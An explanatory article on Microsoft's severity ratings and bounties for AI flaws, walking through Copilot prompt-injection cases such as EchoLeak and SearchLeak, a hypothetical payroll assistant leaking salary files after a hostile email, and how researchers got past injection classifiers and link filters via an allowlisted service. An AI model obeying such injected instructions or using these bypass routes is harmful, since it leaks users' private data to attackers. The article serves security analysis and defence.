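MSRC has to reproduce a flaw before rating it, which can be awkward with a chatbot. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers include the ID of the conversation in which they found the flaw, which presumably lets staff look up the exact exchange. Some reported flaws aren't real. For example, a researcher might give Copilot a program and get back what looks like the program's output, when the model has only made up plausible text. Microsoft generally doesn't pay for such reports.

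Ease of exploitation may explain why some ratings differ from the table. In June 2026, Microsoft gave a Critical rating to a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that took one click to exploit, The Next Web reported. The table suggests a rating of Important for that flaw.

Two careful people could also follow the steps and end up in different rows. Microsoft's example of input extraction is a crafted input that causes a language model to reveal part of another user's input, which is rated Important at most. But the same attack also fits the description of a Critical prompt injection, because the attacker injects instructions that expose another user's data without any action by that user. Microsoft doesn't explain which row takes priority. It describes the ratings as guidelines, so MSRC can choose.

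### One email, three ratings

Suppose Maria works in payroll, and her AI assistant can read her email and files. An attacker sends her an email containing instructions for the assistant, and the assistant follows them. This is indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft's severity rating depends on what happens next.

If the assistant can send information outside the company by itself, it could send a salary file to the attacker while Maria is at lunch. This flaw would be Critical because the attacker gets another user's data without Maria having to do anything.

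If the assistant can't send anything by itself, but can show Maria something that sends the file to the attacker when she clicks it, the flaw is Important. It would still be Important if she had to click five times, although an attack that needs "extensive or unlikely user actions" typically doesn't qualify for a Copilot bounty.

Finally, suppose the assistant can only write summaries. Its summary of the email lists a Tuesday meeting as being on Thursday, and Maria misses it. No data has left the company, and nobody has acted in her name. Microsoft would call this a content-related issue and give it no rating.

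Each time, the model makes the same mistake of following instructions from a stranger's email. The rating depends on what harm the rest of the product allows that mistake to cause. Microsoft could take this assistant from Critical to unrated by removing its ability to send data out or show links, without making the model any harder to fool. This seems sensible, since removing a capability is probably much easier than fixing the model. But it means you can learn little about the model from a rating. If Microsoft put the same model into a product with more capabilities, the same mistake could be rated Critical again.

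Microsoft explains "user interaction" only by contrasting "zero click" with "one or more clicks", so it isn't obvious what counts. Suppose the salary file goes out only after Maria asks the assistant to summarise her inbox, as she does every morning. She has done something, but she hasn't clicked on anything the attacker sent. On a literal reading, her request isn't a click, so the flaw would be Critical.

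The ratings in the prompt injection rows also don't depend on how sensitive the data is. If the rows are read literally, the flaw is Critical whether the assistant leaks salaries or trivial information.

The AI table also doesn't distinguish between attackers inside and outside the victim's organisation. It mentions only "another user", so the flaw would still be Critical if a colleague had sent Maria the email. Microsoft's bug bar for online services, by contrast, distinguishes between attacks within a tenant and attacks across tenants. A tenant is the outermost boundary in a Microsoft service, and usually corresponds to one customer organisation. Injecting commands into a database is Critical if it gives the attacker more rights in a different tenant, but only Important if it does so in the attacker's own.

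The unrated version of the attack could easily be the most expensive. Suppose the false summary gives the attacker's bank account as an employee's new one, and Maria pays the employee's salary into it. The table supports two readings of this case. MSRC could decide that the attacker made a payment through Maria, which would be a privileged action with some user interaction, and therefore Important. It could also decide that the assistant only wrote a false sentence and that Maria made the payment herself.

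### How sure must the attacker be?

Microsoft accepts a report of inferential disclosure only if an attacker could make the inference with sufficient confidence or accuracy, but it doesn't define "sufficient". Invented figures for membership inference show how much depends on the definition.

Suppose an attacker tests people's records against the clinic's model and gets a yes or no for whether each person's record was in the training data. She gets a yes for 10% of the people whose records were in it (the true positive rate) and for 0.1% of the people whose records weren't (the false positive rate).

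How far should she trust a yes? This depends on who is on her list. If a share *p* of the people on it were in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

reliability of a yes = 0.1 × *p* / (0.1 × *p* + 0.001 × (1 − *p*))

Let's say her list has 2,000 names and half of them were in the data. She gets a yes for 100 of those 1,000 patients and for one of the other 1,000 people. So 100 of her 101 yeses are right, or about 99%.

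Her list might instead have 100,000 names, of which 1,000, or 1%, were in the data. With the model, training data and method unchanged, she still gets a yes for 100 patients, but also for 99 of the 99,000 other people. Only 100 of her 199 yeses, or about 50%, are right.

Microsoft's phrase "confidence or accuracy" makes this worse, because the two measures point in opposite directions:

| | Half the list was in the data | 1% of the list was in the data |
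|---|---|---|
| Share of yeses that are right | 99% | 50% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 55% | 99% |
| Share of answers that would be right if she always guessed no | 50% | 99% |

With the short list, the attacker's overall accuracy is only 55%, little better than a coin toss, because she misses 900 of the 1,000 patients. But anyone she does identify was almost certainly a patient. With the long list, her accuracy is 99%, though she could have matched that by guessing that no one on it was a patient.

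A usable definition would have to set a false positive rate, specify how many true members an attack must find at that rate, and assume something about the attacker's list. Even then, one threshold might not suit every kind of data. A named man could lose his job over a 50% chance that he attended an addiction clinic, whereas very few people would mind the same chance that their holiday photo helped to train an image classifier. This may be why Microsoft leaves the question to judgement, though doing so makes the outcome hard for a researcher to predict.

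The decision has little effect on the rating for membership inference, because the flaw is Moderate at most. The threshold matters more elsewhere in the table. If MSRC decides that a reconstructed medical record is accurate enough, the flaw goes from not being a vulnerability to being Important, with no intermediate rating. For a confidential model, it goes straight to Critical. Microsoft gives a "functionally equivalent copy" as its example of model theft, but doesn't specify whether a copy that agrees with the original 95% of the time would count.

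### What Microsoft changed after 2023

In August 2023, Microsoft used the term "command injection" for what it now calls prompt injection. It deliberately avoided the more common name, partly because the instructions can come in a specially crafted image as well as in text. But "command injection" was already the name of an ordinary web vulnerability, which is still listed in the bug bar for online services. Paverd used both terms in his July 2024 interview. The current table uses only "prompt injection".

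The definition also changed, which matters much more than the new name. In 2023, an injected instruction qualified as a vulnerability if it made the model perform a completely different task. Microsoft rated it as more severe if a product showed the manipulated response directly to other users or used it to make decisions that affected them. Under that definition, there was a good case for treating Maria's false summary as a vulnerability, because someone else carried out the attack and the assistant showed her the result. The current definition requires a specific security impact, so manipulated output alone no longer receives a rating.

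Input perturbation is likewise covered less clearly than it was in 2023. If an applicant altered a document so that a bank's model approved his loan and rejected someone else's, the 2023 announcement would have supported a high rating because the decision affected another person. It is hard to find a row in the current table that covers this case.

Microsoft also no longer treats the extraction of a system prompt as a vulnerability, whether the attacker gets the prompt "by interacting with the service or otherwise". In 2023 this was one of the listed types, and its severity depended on the data class of the prompt. Microsoft gives no reason for the change. Perhaps its engineers assume that a determined user will eventually extract the prompt, in which case they should keep secrets out of it. The table's column for input extraction still has a heading that reflects the old rule, "Data classification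 of system prompts/user input".

The largest deletion is the entire model manipulation category, which covered attacks during training. Its two types were data poisoning, as in the 2019 taxonomy, and model poisoning, which meant tampering with the model's architecture, training code or training settings. Anyone who reported either type had to demonstrate an effect on the finished model, for example by showing that a backdoor had survived training and that certain inputs would trigger it.

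Poisoning that affected only the attacker was out of scope in 2023. The November 2024 table rated it Low. On September 16, 2025, Microsoft removed the category from the Copilot bounty, saying only that it did so to match the severity table. One possible reason is that outsiders could hardly ever meet the standard of proof. To show that a backdoor persists in Microsoft's finished model, a researcher would have to poison a model that Microsoft was about to release.

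How MSRC would rate some kinds of data poisoning is now unclear. If an attacker breaks into a server and alters the training data, the older bug bars presumably cover it as tampering. But the Twitter users who corrupted Tay didn't break into anything. Marshall and colleagues still list data poisoning in their supplement, but the severity table no longer has a row for it, so MSRC would have to rely on its right to classify unlisted flaws at its discretion.

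Paverd said in 2024 that the bug bar covered only security issues for the moment, and that there was a plan to think more broadly. The table's title now includes the words "and Content", and Microsoft lists eleven kinds of harmful content below the vulnerabilities, from hate speech to help with chemical weapons, but doesn't give them severity ratings.

More revisions seem likely, since Microsoft promises to keep updating the AI table as new kinds of reports come in. But Microsoft (2026) wrote in May that it was not changing its general bug bar or criteria for fixing flaws "at this time", even though people were finding vulnerabilities faster.

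### Is a stolen model worse than a stolen medical record?

In its current table, Microsoft rates copying a confidential model as Critical and reconstructing confidential training data as Important. For the clinic, copying the model would therefore be rated as more severe than reconstructing the patient records it was trained on.

Microsoft's threat-modelling guide of 2019 ranked these two the other way round.

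There are good arguments for the new order. As Marshall and colleagues point out, a thief can use a stolen model to make inferences about its training data. She can also rehearse attacks on her copy, like the spammer with the copied filter. And she has taken an entire valuable asset, whereas reconstructing a single training record is enough for an Important rating.

Microsoft's rating for flaws that expose training data seems low compared with its bug bar for online services. Under that bug bar, Microsoft rates a missing access check Critical if it exposes another customer's sensitive data. If an attacker gets the same data by querying a model, Microsoft rates the flaw only Important, though the harm to the customer is probably the same.

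Microsoft counts the flaw as a vulnerability only if the data can be reconstructed with sufficient accuracy. Giving the flaw a lower rating because reconstructed data is less certain than a file copied from a server would therefore penalise the same uncertainty twice.

For models, the discrepancy may run in the opposite direction. Microsoft grades confidential source code as Confidential, but it doesn't list model weights as an example of any data class. The online-services table rates every type of flaw as Important when the data is Confidential. If Microsoft grades a model's weights like source code, a flaw that lets an attacker download the exact weights from a badly protected server would be Important, while one that lets an attacker only approximate them through thousands of queries would be Critical. If Microsoft grades the weights as Highly Confidential, both flaws would be Critical.

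The most likely reason for the high rating is commercial. A trained model may be its owner's most valuable asset, and one patient's record is worth much less to the business. This reasoning is reasonable for a single record but weak for ten thousand, and the table rates a flaw that exposes ten thousand patients no higher than a flaw that exposes one.

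## Which AI flaws does Microsoft pay outsiders to find?

Microsoft uses its severity ratings to set bounties as well as to decide what to fix. The bounty for an AI flaw depends on the product, the type of flaw, its severity and how well the researcher wrote the report. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*, a report on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could earn up to $30,000 in August 2026, compared with $100,000 for cloud services and $250,000 for software that runs on customers' own machines.

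### From Bing to Copilot

Microsoft launched its first AI bounty on October 12, 2023, two months after it announced the severity classification. It offered $2,000 to $15,000 for Important and Critical flaws in Bing's chatbot, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. Eligible flaws included gaining access to chat history and bypassing Bing's limits on session length. A researcher would struggle to get paid for bypassing the session limits today, because doing so usually affects nobody else.

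In April 2024, Microsoft moved the programme from Bing to Copilot. By that November, it was offering $4,000 to $30,000, double the original minimum and maximum.

In February 2025, Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* announced rewards of up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws, which had previously earned nothing. It also extended the programme to more consumer products and added the bug bar for online services alongside the one for AI. These changes meant that reports of membership inference and property inference could earn a reward, at least in principle. But MSRC normally closes Moderate cases, so Microsoft could pay for a flaw without fixing it.

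Microsoft ran a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies use with their own email and files. It lasted only 30 days, from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and was open only to researchers in the live round of a hacking contest called Zero Day Quest. They could test Copilot in Outlook, Word, Excel, Teams and other Office products. Maria's payroll assistant would fall under this programme. The advertised awards ranged from $250 to $30,000, although the smallest in the price table was $1,250, and Moderate flaws again earned nothing.

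### How Microsoft works out the amount

A researcher can estimate her award from a price table. She finds the row for her type of flaw and the column for its severity, and the quality of her report then determines which of three amounts she gets. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest. These were the prices for Microsoft 365 Copilot in spring 2026, for high-, medium- and low-quality reports:

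| Type of flaw | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection; unsafe handling of incoming data objects (deserialisation) | $30,000 / $20,000 / $10,000 | $20,000 / $15,000 / $10,000 |
| Improper access control; authentication issues; database and command injection; tricking a server into making requests | $20,000 / $15,000 / $10,000 | $10,000 / $6,000 / $4,000 |
| Inference manipulation; inferential information disclosure; ordinary information disclosure; five other web flaws | $8,000 / $5,000 / $2,000 | $4,000 / $2,500 / $1,250 |

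If a researcher discovers that an email can make Maria's AI assistant send out a salary file without any action from her, Microsoft classifies the flaw as inference manipulation and rates it Critical. A high-quality report of it earns $8,000, and a low-quality report earns $2,000. If Maria has to click on something first, the flaw is rated Important and the researcher can earn at most $4,000. The researcher gets nothing if the email only makes the assistant put a meeting on the wrong day.

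Bounties don't follow severity across the rows. A perfect report of this Critical prompt injection earns less than the $10,000 paid for a poor report of an Important code injection. Researchers going by the bounties alone would therefore look for the code injection, even though engineers going by the ratings alone would fix the prompt injection first.

So the researcher's payment could depend on how Microsoft labels her finding. If MSRC accepted that the assistant had failed to check who may see the salary file, it could treat the flaw as improper access control, and the same report would be worth $20,000. The terms include no rule for classifying a flaw that fits both descriptions.

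In November 2024, by contrast, a Critical prompt injection in the consumer Copilot was worth up to $30,000. The table then had only three rows, all for AI flaws and all with the same prices. The 2026 table listed AI flaws beside ordinary web flaws, and Microsoft seems to have priced them by their usual effect, since an ordinary information leak also paid $8,000. This pricing is consistent, but it put both AI types in the lowest-paid group.

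On October 20, 2026, Microsoft (2026) replaced the quality levels in its bounty programmes with two assessments, Complete and Not Complete. A Complete report must include, among other things, clear steps to reproduce the flaw, a reliable and minimal demonstration, the conditions for the attack, and what an attacker could achieve. If the first submission lacks any required element, the report is Not Complete and may earn less. Microsoft still judges severity separately.

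Reports of AI flaws could have trouble meeting the word "reliable". A prompt injection that works three times in ten may be very useful to an attacker, who can send ten emails, but it is awkward to demonstrate. Microsoft also asks for the root cause "to the extent possible". For many prompt injections, the cause is simply that the model followed text it should have treated as data.

### What earns nothing

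Microsoft's terms for the two Copilot programmes exclude a long list of findings. The ones that matter most for AI are:

- prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker
- answers that are wrong or offensive
- attempts to extract the system prompt
- code that the model only pretends to run
- insecure agents that customers have built themselves
- attacks that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user
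- denial of service
- kinds of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations
- problems that Microsoft can solve by changing the documentation

Microsoft will still read such reports, and its reporting portal has a category for "AI derived harm". But a researcher who lives on bounties can't spend a month on work that pays nothing. She will probably look for a way to get data out of somebody else's account and ignore an assistant that gives dangerous advice, even if she thinks the advice will hurt more people.

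Most of the exclusions are easy to defend. Anyone can make a chatbot produce a false sentence in a few minutes, and if Microsoft paid for each one, MSRC would have time for little else. The exclusion for flaws that Microsoft is already working to mitigate broadly is harder to defend. Microsoft is most likely to be working on a broad mitigation when a kind of attack succeeds in many places, so researchers may lose their reward just as the attack becomes common. They would then report fewer of these flaws while customers were still exposed to them.

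Outsiders may also go unpaid for finding flaws in agents that Microsoft's customers build. If a company gives its agent too much access to company files, an outsider who notices can't expect a Copilot bounty from Microsoft, and the company may not have a bounty programme of its own.

Microsoft's rules for the 2026 contest prohibit extracting training data, model architectures or model weights without explicit permission, even though its AI severity table has rows for these thefts. Microsoft also bans automated testing that generates excessive traffic. A researcher who suspects that she could copy a model may therefore have to stop before her copy is accurate enough to count, so a low number of payments for model theft would be almost no evidence of how easy or hard it is.

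Bounty earnings now also affect researchers' reputations. Microsoft used to rank its Most Valuable Researchers by points, which they could also earn for useful reports on products without a bounty. In February 2026, it announced that from July it would rank them by bounty money earned (Microsoft, 2026). Everyone else with a valid report gets an honourable mention.

### Zero Day Quest and LLMail-Inject

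Microsoft has also tried to direct researchers towards AI with contests. The first Zero Day Quest began with an open research challenge covering Copilot and several cloud products, from November 19, 2024, to January 19, 2025. The best performers joined researchers from Microsoft's leaderboards in an invitation-only round from March 3 to April 3, 2025, which included an event at its Redmond headquarters.

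Microsoft doubled the invited researchers' award for a prompt injection that sent out a user's data without any action by that user. At November 2024 rates, such a report could have earned $60,000. Other Copilot flaws earned an extra 50% or 100%. Microsoft also offered $50,000 to the first person to read the Copilot conversation history of one specified user, and $100,000 for opening a specified SharePoint document from outside the customer's organisation.

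Microsoft offered up to $4 million. It received more than 600 submissions and awarded more than $1.6 million, according to its *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025). That total covers both Copilot and cloud services, so it is not the amount awarded for AI flaws alone. In the same publication, Microsoft promised to keep a 100% bonus on all Copilot awards.

Microsoft raised the pool to $5 million for the next round, as iTnews' *Microsoft raises Zero Day Quest bug bounties to US$5 million* reported. The open challenge ran from August 4 to October 4, 2025, and up to 45 researchers could qualify for the live event in spring 2026. Microsoft paid out $2.3 million for about 700 submissions. Kovacs, in *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest*, reports more than 80 high-impact flaws, again for cloud and AI together. Microsoft's description of them mostly covers stolen credentials,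 weak identity controls and poor separation between customers, which are old problems that can affect an AI service without any attack on its model.

In December 2024, Microsoft and academic partners started LLMail-Inject, a much cheaper contest that dealt only with prompt injection and had a prize fund of $10,000. Contestants tried to get past several defences by writing emails that would make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not requested. The contest drew 208,095 unique attack submissions from 839 participants, according to the organisers' paper. These were attempts against a practice system, so they aren't directly comparable with the 600 reports from Zero Day Quest. The contest produced a large public collection of attacks, including failed ones, which a bounty programme doesn't normally provide.

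### Wider scope and record totals

Until December 2025, Microsoft listed the products that qualified for its bounties. Under the new policy, described in Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), every Microsoft online service qualifies by default, including new services from the day of their release. A flaw in commercial or open-source code that Microsoft didn't write also qualifies if it is Critical and has a "direct and demonstrable impact" on a Microsoft online service.

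This should help with AI products, which often launch before anyone has written bounty terms for them. But the policy covers only Critical flaws. A one-click prompt injection is normally rated Important, so a researcher who finds one in a new service can be paid only if another programme covers it.

By August 2026 the change had brought in more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards, as ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported. Microsoft doesn't specify how many of them concerned AI. Its annual totals have the same limitation:

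| July to June | All bounties | Researchers paid | AI bounties alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | $16.6 million | 343 | Not published |
| 2024–25 | $17 million | 344 | Not published |
| 2025–26 | Over $20 million | 562 | Not published |

The first two rows come from Microsoft (2024) and Microsoft (2025), and ITPro gives the totals for the third. SecurityWeek reports earlier totals of roughly $13 million a year between 2020 and 2023. The annual figures include the Zero Day Quest awards, so adding those awards to the annual figures would count some of the money twice.

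These numbers aren't enough to work out what share of the bounties went to AI flaws. The Zero Day Quest awards were about a tenth of each year's total, but they include an unknown amount for cloud flaws and leave out ordinary Copilot bounties from the rest of the year. Microsoft has also added an AI award category to its programme for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, its business applications, but the totals don't list those awards separately.

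### Do higher payouts mean more risk?

Total payouts grew by nearly a fifth in 2025–26, but the number of paid researchers grew by almost two thirds, so average earnings per researcher fell from $49,000 to about $36,000. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) counts 2,531 eligible reports in that year.

Microsoft had widened the scope, and it attributed part of the rise in submissions to researchers' use of AI, so its products had not necessarily become a fifth more dangerous. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a similar rise, with 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

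Microsoft's payouts can rise sharply even when a product's risk hasn't changed. Suppose a product has 20 flaws, each eligible for a $10,000 reward, and researchers find two in a year, so Microsoft pays $20,000. It fixes both, but an update introduces two more. The following year Microsoft doubles the reward, twice as many people look, and they find four. Microsoft now pays $80,000, four times as much, although the product had 20 flaws at the start of both years.

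Payouts also exclude flaws that Microsoft finds itself. In October 2026 it fixed a record 1,413 flaws in one monthly update, with help from AI, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total*. That is more than half the number of eligible bounty reports in the year to June.

A payout is still good evidence that someone outside the company, working under restrictive rules, found a flaw that MSRC accepted. The 2026 contest turned up about 80 high-impact flaws, so at least that many existed. Low payouts are much weaker evidence of safety, particularly for harms that Microsoft excludes.

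Individual reports would be more informative than the totals. Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted after December 1, 2026, and earn $10,000 or more. It will publish them once it has fixed the flaw and at least 30 days have passed, with exceptions for some special events. If Microsoft adopted the same threshold, many of its AI reports might never be published. At spring 2026 prices, even a perfect report on Maria's assistant would have earned only $8,000.

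## What happened when the ratings met real reports about Copilot?

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it closely resembles the worst version of Maria's problem. An attacker sends an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot reads the email while scanning the user's messages, follows the instructions, and takes sensitive information from the user's files and chats. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

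EchoLeak fits Microsoft's severity table better than any other public case. Microsoft rated it Critical, as the table prescribes for a zero-click leak of another user's data. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on June 11, 2025, and told Goldman that no customers had been affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also knew of no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

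The fix took five months, which Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman was "on the (very) high side". Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered further security issues around the flaw in May. Gruss said it also took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft had more than one hole to close because Aim had reported several versions of the attack, according to Ravia (2025) in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

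### The same word for 6.5 and 9.3

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. Both used the same formula. It combines one number for how easy the attack is with another for how much damage it does, and both scorers put the ease of attack at 3.9. They differed only on the damage:

NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3

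Microsoft counted a small loss of integrity, which NVD did not. It also decided that the damage spread beyond the component with the flaw, which raises the score, partly through the factor of 1.08. That second decision alone would have raised NVD's score to 8.6. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether Outlook, which holds the stolen emails, is a separate component from Copilot. The damage has spread if it is, but not if the two are parts of one service, and both views are plausible.

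Microsoft's own rating doesn't depend on this question and barely varies among the Copilot flaws in the CVE catalogue. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) cover two more leaks that needed no user action. The last row of this table comes from Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

| Flaw | Published | Must a user act? | Microsoft's rating | Microsoft's CVSS score |
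|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | No | Critical | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-53787 | August 2025 | No | Critical | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-59252 | October 2025 | No | Critical | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | June 2026 | Yes | Critical | 6.5 |

SearchLeak is the exception to the severity table, because Microsoft rated it Critical instead of Important even though it recorded that a user has to act. The security company Varonis found that an attacker could steal a victim's emails, calendar entries and files if the victim clicked one link. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to stop it, as The Next Web points out. The stolen emails could include security codes, according to Varonis's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance published.

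NVD gave SearchLeak 7.5, the same as EchoLeak. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that NVD assumed the attack needed no user interaction, which seems to conflict with the click that Varonis describes. Like NVD, Microsoft rates the two flaws as equally severe, but its own CVSS scores for them are 2.8 points apart.

Ease of exploitation may explain the rating, but outsiders also see only some of MSRC's decisions. Microsoft normally publishes a CVE for a flaw in its cloud services only if the flaw is Critical. If MSRC had followed the table and rated SearchLeak Important, the flaw would probably not be in the catalogue. MSRC may have rated many other one-click flaws Important, in line with the table, but outsiders cannot count them.

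### A CVE for software that nobody can patch

The CVE catalogue developed around software that customers install. A company looks up a flaw, checks whether it has an affected version, and updates. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so these steps don't apply. The EchoLeak record has a dash in place of a version number and a tag for services that only the vendor hosts. In the SearchLeak record, Microsoft says that users don't need to do anything and that it published the CVE "to provide further transparency".

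Other tools built on the catalogue don't always account for this. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak a probability of about 7%, higher than for about 94% of flaws, although Microsoft had fixed its servers well over a year before.

A cloud CVE is still useful as a public admission that the flaw existed, but customers might not get even that admission for Copilot flaws rated Important.

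### The log with missing entries

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman was testing a product for his company, Pistachio, and needed Copilot to create entries in an audit log, which companies keep to see who has opened which files. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally records that Copilot read it, but Korman noticed that the record was sometimes missing. He then found that a small change to the request reliably kept the access out of the log. An employee about to join a competitor could read files through Copilot without leaving the usual trace, and an honest employee could cause the same gap by accident.

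Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman's account of the flaw, includes MSRC's replies. He reported the flaw immediately. By July 10, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although MSRC's portal still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the problem. MSRC told him on August 2 that the full fix would arrive on August 17, 44 days after the discovery. MSRC rated the flaw Important and did not issue a CVE.

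This rating doesn't follow from Microsoft's AI severity table. The employee reads files that he has permission to read, no data goes to a stranger, and nobody acts in another user's name. The victim is the employer, whose records are now wrong. MSRC may have used the older bug bar for online services, which Microsoft had applied to Copilot reports since February, or its own judgement. Either way, the rating was consistent with the one MSRC gave another flaw. In September 2025, Datadog reported that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, wasn't logging certain administrative actions, such as changes to who could use an agent. MSRC rated that flaw Important too, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026).

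The main dispute between Korman and MSRC was over whether to tell customers. MSRC first told him that it issues CVEs when customers have to take action to stay protected, which they didn't here. This can't have been the whole explanation, because Microsoft had issued a CVE for EchoLeak only two months earlier, and customers didn't have to do anything about that either. When Korman objected, MSRC explained that the flaw was rated Important, not Critical. He accepts that withholding a CVE for that reason matches Microsoft's policy, but thinks the policy is wrong. On August 14, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw at all.

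One argument for Microsoft's policy is that a large cloud service gets fixes constantly, and customers who received a notice about each one would soon stop reading them. A notice may also seem pointless when the fix is automatic.

But a fix to Copilot doesn't restore the entries missing from last month's log. Korman gives the example of companies subject to HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. These companies may rely on the log to show who has looked at patients' records. They have to decide whether they can still trust their logs from before August 18, and they can't do that if they don't know there was a problem. Korman's argument is stronger than Microsoft's, because Microsoft asked whether customers had to do anything to be safe from now on, while customers use an audit log to check what has already happened.

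Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. The fix therefore came about a year after Bargury's disclosure. heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* emphasized that delay. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* used the word "Critical" in its headline but gave Microsoft's actual rating, Important, in the article.

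### Vulnerabilities or limits of the model?

In early January 2026, the security researcher John Russell published four findings about Copilot. He had made it reveal its system prompt, got around its restrictions on file uploads, and run commands inside its sandbox, a sealed-off environment where Copilot can execute code. Microsoft had closed his cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by the security blog HackingPassion. The findings received no rating or CVE, and no fix was pending.

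The published rules predict this outcome. Microsoft had excluded system prompts from the table more than a year earlier. The sandbox exists so that code can run without affecting anything else, so running a command there crosses no boundary unless the command reaches something outside it. The upload restriction is a less clear case, because its importance depends on what Copilot does with the forbidden file. But Microsoft also requires an effect on someone other than the attacker, and the public accounts of Russell's findings show none.

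TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* describes the wider argument that followed among security experts. Some considered the leak of a system prompt serious, while others thought it was an inevitable result of the limits of language models in general rather than a flaw in Copilot.

Russell replied that he had tried the same methods on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that Claude had refused them all. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that every language model must behave as Copilot did, but not to Microsoft. A model that refuses four requests might accept a fifth, and more importantly, Microsoft's test isn't whether the model refuses. Whether someone can talk a model into using a sandbox doesn't matter much if the sandbox works, but a broken sandbox is a serious flaw even in a model that usually refuses.

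One expert in the same dispute mentioned a different case in which hidden text in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. This could easily have a victim, since people open documents that others send them. But the AI table still has no rating for strange output, and Microsoft handles crashes under its older bug bars.

Critics suspect that Microsoft defines vulnerabilities to suit itself, and there is some evidence for this. Microsoft writes the rules, decides which reports meet them, and can change them without explanation, as it did when it stopped counting the extraction of system prompts as a vulnerability. A narrow definition also saves it money and embarrassment.

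Microsoft's ratings are evidence that it doesn't use its discretion only to play down flaws. It rated SearchLeak higher than its table required, and it accepted two logging flaws that the AI table doesn't mention. Microsoft seems to apply its definition honestly, but the definition leaves out a lot.

Security companies use their discoveries as advertising, and the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros, an independent site about Microsoft's business software, admits to an instinctive suspicion of their reports. Even so, the site's *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls a report from one such company, Zenity, "sobering reading". Zenity had built a replica of a customer-service agent that Microsoft promoted as a model example. A single email made the replica reply to the attacker with customer data from Salesforce, a sales database. The effect matches the Critical row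 of Microsoft's table, but customers would build agents like this one themselves, and it isn't obvious whether the flaw belongs to them or to Microsoft.

### What a fix repairs

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak by blocking the ways in which the researchers had exploited Copilot's confusion of instructions with data. The fix did not make Copilot able to tell the two apart. Gruss blamed a basic design flaw in AI agents, which process trusted and untrusted data "in the same ‘thought process’", and thought that a long-term remedy would need a fundamental redesign. Microsoft (2025) also calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of modern language models in its account of its defences, published a month after EchoLeak became public.

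Microsoft therefore uses several layers of defence. The first tries to stop the model from following a stranger's instructions. In a technique called Spotlighting, the application marks outside text before passing it to the model, and tells the model never to obey marked text. It can put a random marker at each end of the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the whole text. The second layer is Prompt Shields, a separate classifier trained on known attacks, which looks for injections in the incoming text.

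Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of catching each malicious email, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. A real attacker would do better by changing the wording after each failure.

The third layer is meant to prevent harm from injections that succeed. Microsoft can limit which files Copilot may read, block known ways of sending data out, and require the user's approval before an action. For example, Copilot in Outlook can write an email, but the user has to send it. Some of these defences are deterministic, which means they always stop a particular attack whatever the model does. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through an image that loaded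 automatically, Microsoft blocked that method outright.

Such a guarantee covers only what the engineers thought to block. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, Aim's researchers got past the classifier for injections and a filter that removed suspicious links. They then studied the list of addresses from which images could load, and found a Microsoft service through which they could send the data out. The list presumably worked as designed, blocking every address that wasn't on it.

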